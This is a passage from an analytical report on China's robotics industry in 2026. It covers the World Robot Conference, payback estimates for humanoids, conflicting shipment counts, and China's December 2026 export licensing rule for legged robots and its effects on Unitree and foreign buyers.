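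A3 has been lobbying in Washington for a national robotics strategy since 2025, so Burnstein's praise of Chinese planning was also an argument for what his association wants at home. A3 also has a commercial reason to maintain relations with China, since he estimates that 40 to 50 of its nearly 1,500 member companies are Chinese. Zhang does not quote him on the FCC decision, so it is unclear from the interview whether he thought cooperation on standards could survive it.

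Juha Röning of euRobotics told Li that China's robotics had developed faster than he expected and that he had more than one Chinese robot in his laboratory. He also thought the market's interest was shifting from whether robots could run and do somersaults to whether they could repeat a job reliably in a warehouse or factory.

Jack Perry Jr. had a more direct stake as chair of a company called LEC Robotics and of the 48 Group, a British network that promotes trade with China. He said European demand was strong and many possible uses were still unexplored. He told People's Daily that Chinese makers could not succeed in Europe through exports and distributors alone. They would also have to test their products there, make their software comply with local rules and set up repair services.

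The heads of two national associations wanted Chinese robots for their countries. Jacques Eone of Cameroon was considering them for farming, mining and security, and wanted local firms to adapt the software and do the repairs. Bikash Gurung of Nepal called China the market leader and said his association was helping to spread Chinese robots. He accepted that automation could replace some jobs and proposed training young people in response.

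Several scientists were more cautious. Verl said that the supply of humanoids was exploding while real demand still had to develop, and urged the industry to deliver what it had promised. Andrés Kecskeméthy, who heads an international federation for the science of machines, gave a keynote speech at the opening. He listed balance, adaptation to complicated settings and the shortage of real-world data among the unsolved problems, and said that safety rules were incomplete, according to *China's humanoid robot industry surges to commanding global lead* (2026), by the Pakistani news agency APP. Seth Hutchinson of Northeastern University in the United States argued that physical or electronic fences were not enough to protect people who share a space with robots, and that engineers should build safety into the calculation a robot uses to choose its movements.

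Most of these interviews appeared in Chinese state media, whose editors chose the guests and the quotations, so the praise is weak evidence of what foreign visitors in general thought. The criticism deserves more attention because those editors had little reason to include it.

### The initiative on beneficial robots

During the conference, its two hosts, the Chinese Institute of Electronics and the World Robot Cooperation Organization, issued a "Development Initiative on Intelligent Robots for the Positive and for Good" with 268 other institutions and companies. The Beijing Municipal Government calls these 268 signatories international but does not name them.

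According to the government's summary, the initiative calls for benevolent development, openness and inclusiveness, and joint development with shared benefits. The summary includes no specific duties, deadlines or penalties. In Chinese official usage, an initiative of this type is a public appeal, so signing it probably commits a company to very little. The summary also doesn't cover weapons or data security, the two main American complaints against Unitree.

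The organisers announced a more practical programme alongside it, the "Global Robot Application Exploration Plan". They intend to collect proposed uses for robots from around the world and select 1,000 a year. People will be able to try robots for these uses free of charge and develop them further. If the plan goes ahead on that scale, it could bring Chinese robots to many foreign developers, as Unitree's open platform has already done in American laboratories.

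### Spectacle and useful work

The conference opened on the day Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai. They rose nearly six-fold, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard, after small investors had applied for more than 8,000 times the shares available to them. Zhidongxi reported that the opening price valued the company at more than 444.9 billion yuan, or roughly $65 billion. The FCC decision evidently did not deter these investors. That valuation depends on future sales, while most of the Western coverage focused on how much useful work the robots could already do.

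Castillo watched Unitree's robots box, dance and play table tennis against a person, and cited experts who thought many humanoids were still better at performing than at working. At another stand, a robot with mechanical arms tried for several minutes to fold a shirt and failed. The failure is some evidence of the robots' limits because exhibitors choose their own demonstrations, but it was one robot at one stand. Cloth is difficult for any robot to handle because it changes shape at every touch. However, China IP News pictured machines from another exhibitor, Anyverse Dynamics, folding socks at the same show.

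Reuters found that large-scale use beyond pilot projects remained limited. However, Leju, a maker of industrial humanoids, told Reuters that its robots worked in major European factories and in Chinese car plants, and were as efficient as a person. A sales representative for Robotera said that its parcel sorter, a humanoid torso on a wheeled base, was 85% as effective as a human worker. Neither company described how it had measured efficiency.

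Some Chinese exhibitors were as cautious as the foreign press. Zhang Guibing, head of the car maker Chery's robotics division, told Reuters that humanoids might need about a decade to mature before they were adopted rapidly. In an earlier Reuters report carried by GDN Online, Yu Chao, who runs Lumos, expected companies that could not create value for a customer to be "washed out". Tilton reported for DW that dexterity and control had improved significantly but that fully autonomous, general-purpose robots were still years away.

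By contrast, the Global Times editorial *When the West is struggling with direction, China’s robotics takes another step* (2026) argued that China had moved ahead by combining mass production with a large and varied home market, while Westerners were "endlessly debating" the merits of different approaches. It presented Unitree's listing as a result of that system. Yet it conceded that the United States and Europe led in basic algorithms, that Japan and South Korea were strong in precision components, and that the industry had "yet to experience a full-scale boom". The editorial and Reuters therefore broadly agree on the state of the technology. They disagree about whether China's factories and home market make success likely, which a trade show cannot determine.

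Chinese readers got a more flattering version of the foreign coverage. Xinhua cited AP on the variety and quality of the robots but left out the robot's failure with a shirt and the remark about foreign exhibitors. A digest on the state portal China.com.cn, Li Zhi's *外媒观察丨全球聚焦2026世界机器人大会* (2026), went further and listed cloth folding among the things that, according to AP, showed the industry's vitality. The digest did report that analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley thought a shortage of training data still limited robots' understanding of the physical world.

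### When would a humanoid pay for itself?

Reuters reported that the Chinese brokerage Guotai Securities had compared the cost of an industrial humanoid with the wages of a worker who earned 80,000 yuan a year. For a buyer to recover the money from saved wages in two years, the robot and its upkeep could together cost no more than about 160,000 yuan. But MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, found that such robots typically cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, which would take roughly four to six years to recover.

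The answer depends heavily on how much work the robot does, so the table adds two cases. In one, the robot does 85% of one worker's job, as Robotera claims its sorter does. In the other, it covers two full shifts and so replaces two workers.

| Cost of robot (yuan) | Replaces one worker | Does 85% of one job | Replaces two workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.0 year |
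| 300,000 | 3.8 years | 4.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 500,000 | 6.3 years | 7.4 years | 3.1 years |

Guotai's 160,000 yuan includes maintenance, whereas the two higher figures appear to be prices alone. If upkeep cost a tenth of the purchase price each year, a 300,000-yuan robot that replaced one worker would save only 50,000 yuan a year and take six years to pay for itself. A 500,000-yuan robot would save 30,000 yuan a year and take almost 17 years, which is probably longer than it would last. These calculations also leave out the cost of the engineers who set the robot up and step in when it gets stuck.

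A factory that runs day and night therefore has the strongest reason to buy a robot, provided it can work both shifts. A European or American employer who pays workers several times 80,000 yuan could recover the cost much sooner, which helps to explain why Chinese makers want foreign customers.

### Counting humanoids

Coverage of the conference included two very different counts of humanoid shipments. Smart Analytics Global, a market research firm, estimated that manufacturers shipped about 19,100 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Chinese companies made more than 97% of them, or roughly 18,500. But according to an industry report the organisers released at the main forum, China alone shipped over 40,000 in the same six months, which the report also gave as 97% of the world total.

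The two figures cannot both be right if they describe the same kind of machine. The most likely explanation is that the conference report used a broader definition. A count could include or leave out torsos on wheels, such as Robotera's sorter, and small, cheap humanoids, such as Noetix's child-sized Bumi. The two sources may also have counted at different stages, such as production and delivery to customers. The matching 97% does not explain the difference, because very different totals can produce the same share.

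Forecasts for the whole year differ in the same way. Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Li Zhi's digest. That fits the lower count, since the higher count of 40,000 by the end of June would leave only 10,000 for the rest of the year. China's industry ministry expected output of more than 100,000, which fits the higher count. Nobody can convert one series into the other without the definitions, so comparisons between years should use a single source.

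Customs figures do not resolve the difference either. Yicai reported that China exported more than 10,000 "intelligent bionic robots" to over 90 countries in the first half of the year. The category's name could cover robot dogs as well as humanoids, so subtracting these exports from either total would not reliably show how many humanoids stayed in China.

On either count, Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids shipped, and their production is growing very fast. Unit counts are a much weaker measure of revenue or technical ability, because a small, cheap humanoid counts the same as an industrial model that costs 500,000 yuan. Prototypes that an American company keeps in its laboratory may not be counted at all.

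Shipped robots are not necessarily put to work. Georg Stieler, the robotics consultant, estimated that 50% to 70% of the humanoids produced this year could end up in "data factories", where they collect training data and do no productive work for paying customers. If that share applied to the 19,100, only about 5,700 to 9,600 robots would be left for all other uses, including research, entertainment and factory work.

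These robots may still be useful. Morgan Stanley named training data as the main shortage, and Burnstein argued that robots improve by collecting it. But he was talking about robots in real workplaces, and a data factory may not reproduce the faults and surprises that occur there. If the data make the next models good enough to sell to ordinary employers, this year's shipments will have been an early investment. Otherwise, much of the demand could disappear once the data factories have all the robots they need.

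## China controls exports of legged robots, November and December 2026

In August the hosts of the WRC appealed for openness and joint development. On 30 November 2026 China's commerce ministry and customs administration announced that exporters will need a government licence to sell certain high-performance legged robots abroad, along with some of their joints, software and technology. The rule takes effect on 29 December. It names no target country, so it applies to exports to Germany or Brazil as well as the United States. Yicai stressed that the rule requires a licence and does not ban exports.

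### Which robots need a licence

The official announcement sets separate thresholds for robots that walk on feet and for wheel-legged robots, which have wheels at the ends of their legs. A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of the conditions in its column.

| Feature | Robot that walks on feet | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 80 kg or more at rated load with battery, or 65 kg or more without battery | Same |
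| Working temperature | Stable at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

A robot dog that can climb a 30 cm ledge therefore needs a licence even if it is slow and light. The condition on radio could cause disputes. The Chinese word normally means a radio set, but if customs officers took it to include Wi-Fi, nearly every robot dog would need a licence.

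Robots with one or two legs are exempt unless they can be joined into a controlled machine. Walking humanoids such as Unitree's G1, H2 and R1 therefore don't need an export licence. Bloomberg's first report, quoted in Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026), included humanoids among the restricted robots, which is misleading about the machines themselves. Humanoids on wheeled bases, such as Robotera's parcel sorter, also appear to be outside the rule, because it defines a legged robot as one that moves on legs.

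The rule mainly affects industrial quadrupeds. Yi (2026) found in *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？*, a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, that the published performance of Unitree's B2 and A2 may reach the thresholds. Smaller robot dogs for homes, shows and classrooms are less likely to need a licence. The higher thresholds in the second column apply to wheel-legged models, such as Unitree's B2-W and the Lynx series from its Hangzhou rival Deep Robotics. The ministry has not published a list of models, and whether a particular robot needs a licence may depend on its configuration.

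The rule on parts covers integrated joints, which combine a motor, gears, a position sensor and a driver in one unit, but only if the maker designed them specifically for a controlled robot. The joint must also produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque (turning force) and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. A 2 kg joint that produces 220 newton-metres meets both thresholds, since it produces 110 per kilogram, but a 3 kg joint with the same torque produces only about 73 per kilogram and is not covered. Joints designed only for an exempt humanoid are not covered, however strong they are.

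The software and technology rules are much broader because they apply to all legged robots, including humanoids. Exporters will need a licence for operating systems, simulators, data-collection and model-training systems, and platforms that link robots to the cloud, if these are specially designed for legged robots. The ten controlled technologies include dexterous hands, navigation, decision-making and the coordination of several robots. The only research exemption is for motion and task control technology used in basic research.

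A Chinese company could therefore export a humanoid without a licence but need one to supply the simulator in which a customer trains it. The announcement does not explain how customs will treat software already installed in an exempt robot. Yi expects more careful legal checks to be necessary for companies such as Unitree and Agibot, which offer foreign developers open platforms, software licences and joint research.

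### How licensing works

Exporters apply to the commerce ministry. According to a guide that Beijing's authorities issued on 2 December, the ministry should normally decide within 45 working days of accepting an application. Some special reviews do not count towards this limit. There is no fee, but exporters must show who will use the robot and for what.

If an exempt robot's performance is close to a threshold, the exporter must still declare that the robot is not controlled and give the exact figures. Customs can question the declaration and hold the goods until it is satisfied.

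### The effect on Unitree and its rivals

Unitree's shares fell by more than 9% at one point on 1 December and closed down 8.04%. Some reports give 7.87%, which was the figure around midday, when an index of Chinese robot companies was down only 2.25%. Investors evidently thought Unitree was unusually exposed. The company told Blue Whale News that it was still assessing the policy and would make an announcement if it found a material effect.

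The prospectus puts Unitree's 2025 overseas revenue at 732 million yuan, more than eight times the 2023 figure and 43.65% of revenue from its main business. The United States accounted for 13.3% of revenue, so about 70% of overseas revenue came from other countries. The Chinese rule therefore applies to markets that the FCC decision did not affect.

But the revenue at risk is far below 43.65%. Humanoids brought in 868 million yuan in 2025, more than the 698 million from quadrupeds, and most of the quadrupeds were not industrial models. Morgan Stanley estimated that industrial quadrupeds would supply about 10% of Unitree's revenue in 2026, including sales within China. If Unitree sold them abroad in the same proportion as its other products, the exports that need a licence would make up a little over 4% of revenue. The ministry could still approve those exports, so the fall in the shares looks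 large unless investors feared refusals or wider controls later.

Other companies may have more to lose than Unitree. The research firm Counterpoint ranked Unitree first in quadrupeds overall in the first half of 2026 but fourth in those for industrial use, behind companies including Zhiyuan Kutuo, which carries Agibot's Chinese brand name, and Deep Robotics. Kutuo delivered 40% of its robots abroad. Deep Robotics got more than half of its 2025 revenue from one industrial series, whose robots sold for an average of 287,500 yuan, and its overseas revenue grew by about 500% that year. The humanoid maker UBTech said the controls had no direct effect on its business, but its shares fell by about 3.8%.

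Georg Stieler expected the extra bureaucracy to hurt Chinese developers even if the ministry approved most applications (Mills, 2026, *Legged Robot Exports Restricted by China in New Controls*).

### Why Beijing acted

The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the items had potential military uses, including reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the controls would protect national security and meet China's non-proliferation obligations. The hardware thresholds fit this explanation well, since an army has obvious uses for a robot that works at −30°C, carries a satellite link and walks 15 km. Chinese troops had already used an armed Unitree quadruped in exercises. The explanation is awkward for Unitree because Beijing now officially treats robots of this class as having military uses, which is close to what American critics had argued, though it does not show that Unitree works for the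 Chinese army.

Many commentators instead saw the controls as retaliation for the FCC decision. Steven Boykey Sidley (2026) presented them this way in *Crossed Wires*, a column for South Africa's Daily Maverick, and Mills said they were widely read as a response. The best evidence for this view is the commerce ministry's threat on 30 July to take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington did not withdraw the decision.

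But China had already taken more direct measures in August. On 5 August, eight days after the FCC decision, the ministry tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States. It also took countermeasures against several American entities, according to a weekly digest from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre. The November rule came almost four months later and applies to every country. It does not cover humanoids, nearly all of which come from China. If Beijing had mainly wanted to hurt American robotics, it would probably have started with the humanoids that American laboratories buy. Retaliation may have influenced the rule's timing, but it does not explain its content well.

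Another possible motive is to keep know-how in China. The evidence is that the software and technology list covers humanoids although the machines themselves are exempt. Beijing can let companies sell finished humanoids while it controls the export of the methods for designing and training them. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, published months before the announcement, described Chinese policies that aimed to keep entire industrial value chains within the country. The ministry has also applied controls to other machinery, including tunnel-boring machines in October. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Georgetown analyst Jacob Feldgoise as saying that "robotics is no exception", so he too seems to see a wider pattern.

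The controls could also help Beijing bargain, since the ministry can approve licences quickly or slowly as relations change. The ministry said it had notified governments with which it holds export-control talks and was willing to discuss the policy with them. In July, *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (Stan, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that named rare earths and Tesla's and Nvidia's access to the Chinese market as Beijing's leverage. These were much stronger threats than licensing exports of robot dogs.

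Robots probably came up in trade talks on 30 July, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng complained about recent American restrictions in a video call with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. People's Daily Online's *Washington's robot ban misses the bigger picture* (2026) mentions the FCC decision immediately after that complaint. It is unconfirmed whether Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed robots when they met in September and November. China announced its controls after the November meeting, which was odd timing if it wanted a concession there.

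The military explanation best fits the hardware rules, and the desire to keep know-how at home best fits the software rules, so China probably had both motives.

### What each side needs from the other

Foreign humanoid makers depend on China for parts. MERICS reported that China has 63% of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid components. Chinese firms are strong in actuators, the devices that move a robot's limbs, and in the rare earths used in motor magnets. This helps explain why Unitree's G1 is cheaper than Tesla's Optimus or Boston Dynamics' Atlas. MERICS put the G1 at about €11,650, the Optimus at roughly €25,800 and the Atlas at more than €120,000.

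Mills warned that the November controls could interrupt supplies to American humanoid developers, including Tesla, which reportedly relies on Chinese components. That risk looks small for now because the rule does not cover joints designed for two-legged humanoids, or ordinary motors and magnets. Mills also counted robot hands as controlled hardware, but the announcement controls the technology for them. China's separate controls on rare earths are a more serious danger to foreign humanoid makers, which cannot easily build strong, compact motors without rare-earth magnets.

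China has its own gaps in hardware. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that position robot parts precisely, according to MERICS. A Chinese ranking of competitiveness in key components gave Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C.

The same ranking gave American companies an A for computing, the area where China depends on them most. MERICS found that most major Chinese robot makers work with Nvidia's products in some way. Unitree, UBTech, Galbot, EngineAI and Agibot were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer.

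American chip controls have mostly left out these robot computers. They concentrate on data-centre chips, which companies use in large groups to train AI models. A Jetson module has strong processing power, but it is poorly suited to training because it has relatively low memory bandwidth and no means of connecting to other chips. The controls can therefore make it harder for a Chinese company to train a robot's model without stopping it from buying the computer that runs the model inside the robot. MERICS thought the controls might extend to the modules as they became more powerful. The Commerce Department could also put a robot maker on its Entity List, which would restrict sales to that company even of products the chip rules do not cover.

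Each government could do far more damage than it has so far. Washington has not stopped sales of Nvidia's robot computers to China, and Beijing has not required export licences for humanoids or their joints. Either step would also hurt companies at home, because Nvidia would lose customers and Chinese parts makers would lose foreign orders.

### Buyers in Europe, Japan and elsewhere

Unlike the FCC rule, which restricts importers and sellers in the United States, China's rule restricts exporters in China, wherever their customers are, and covers old models as well as new ones. It makes no exception for foreign companies that manufacture in China.

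| Sale | American FCC rule | Chinese export licence |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 to an American laboratory | No obstacle, already authorized | Not for the robot itself |
| New Unitree humanoid to an American shop | Needs conditional approval | Not for the robot itself |
| Unitree B2 to an American factory | No obstacle, already authorized | Probably needed |
| New high-performance Chinese quadruped to an American factory | Needs conditional approval | Needed |
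| Unitree B2 to a German power company | Does not apply | Probably needed |
| Unitree G1 to a Japanese university | Does not apply | Not for the robot itself |

European buyers of humanoids may benefit from the FCC rule. If it keeps new models out of the United States, their makers have more reason to compete for European customers on price and service. Lian Jye Su of Omdia told CNN that many Chinese vendors saw Europe as their main destination, according to humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*.

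A European power company that wants robot dogs to inspect its substations is worse off, because it may have to wait about nine weeks longer for delivery, and perhaps again for a replacement joint. Yi thought such delays could help Boston Dynamics and ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged robots. ANYbotics would gain mainly outside the United States, though, because the FCC rule also applies to new robots built in Switzerland.

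Some buyers will face a ban rather than a delay, because once the robots are on China's list of dual-use goods, existing bans on dual-use exports to particular customers will cover them too. In January, China restricted such exports to Japanese military users and to anyone else who might strengthen Japan's military. In February, it divided 40 Japanese entities between an export control list and a watch list (Jiang and Xiong, 2026, *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*). CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* describes a similar listing of European entities. The ban on the ten American entities that China listed in June will also cover the robots.

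Unitree's five largest foreign customers in the first nine months of 2025 included at least one from Japan and one from Germany. A Japanese university with no military work can probably still get a B2, though it may have to explain what the robot is for. A Japanese company on the export control list probably cannot get a B2, but it could still buy a G1.
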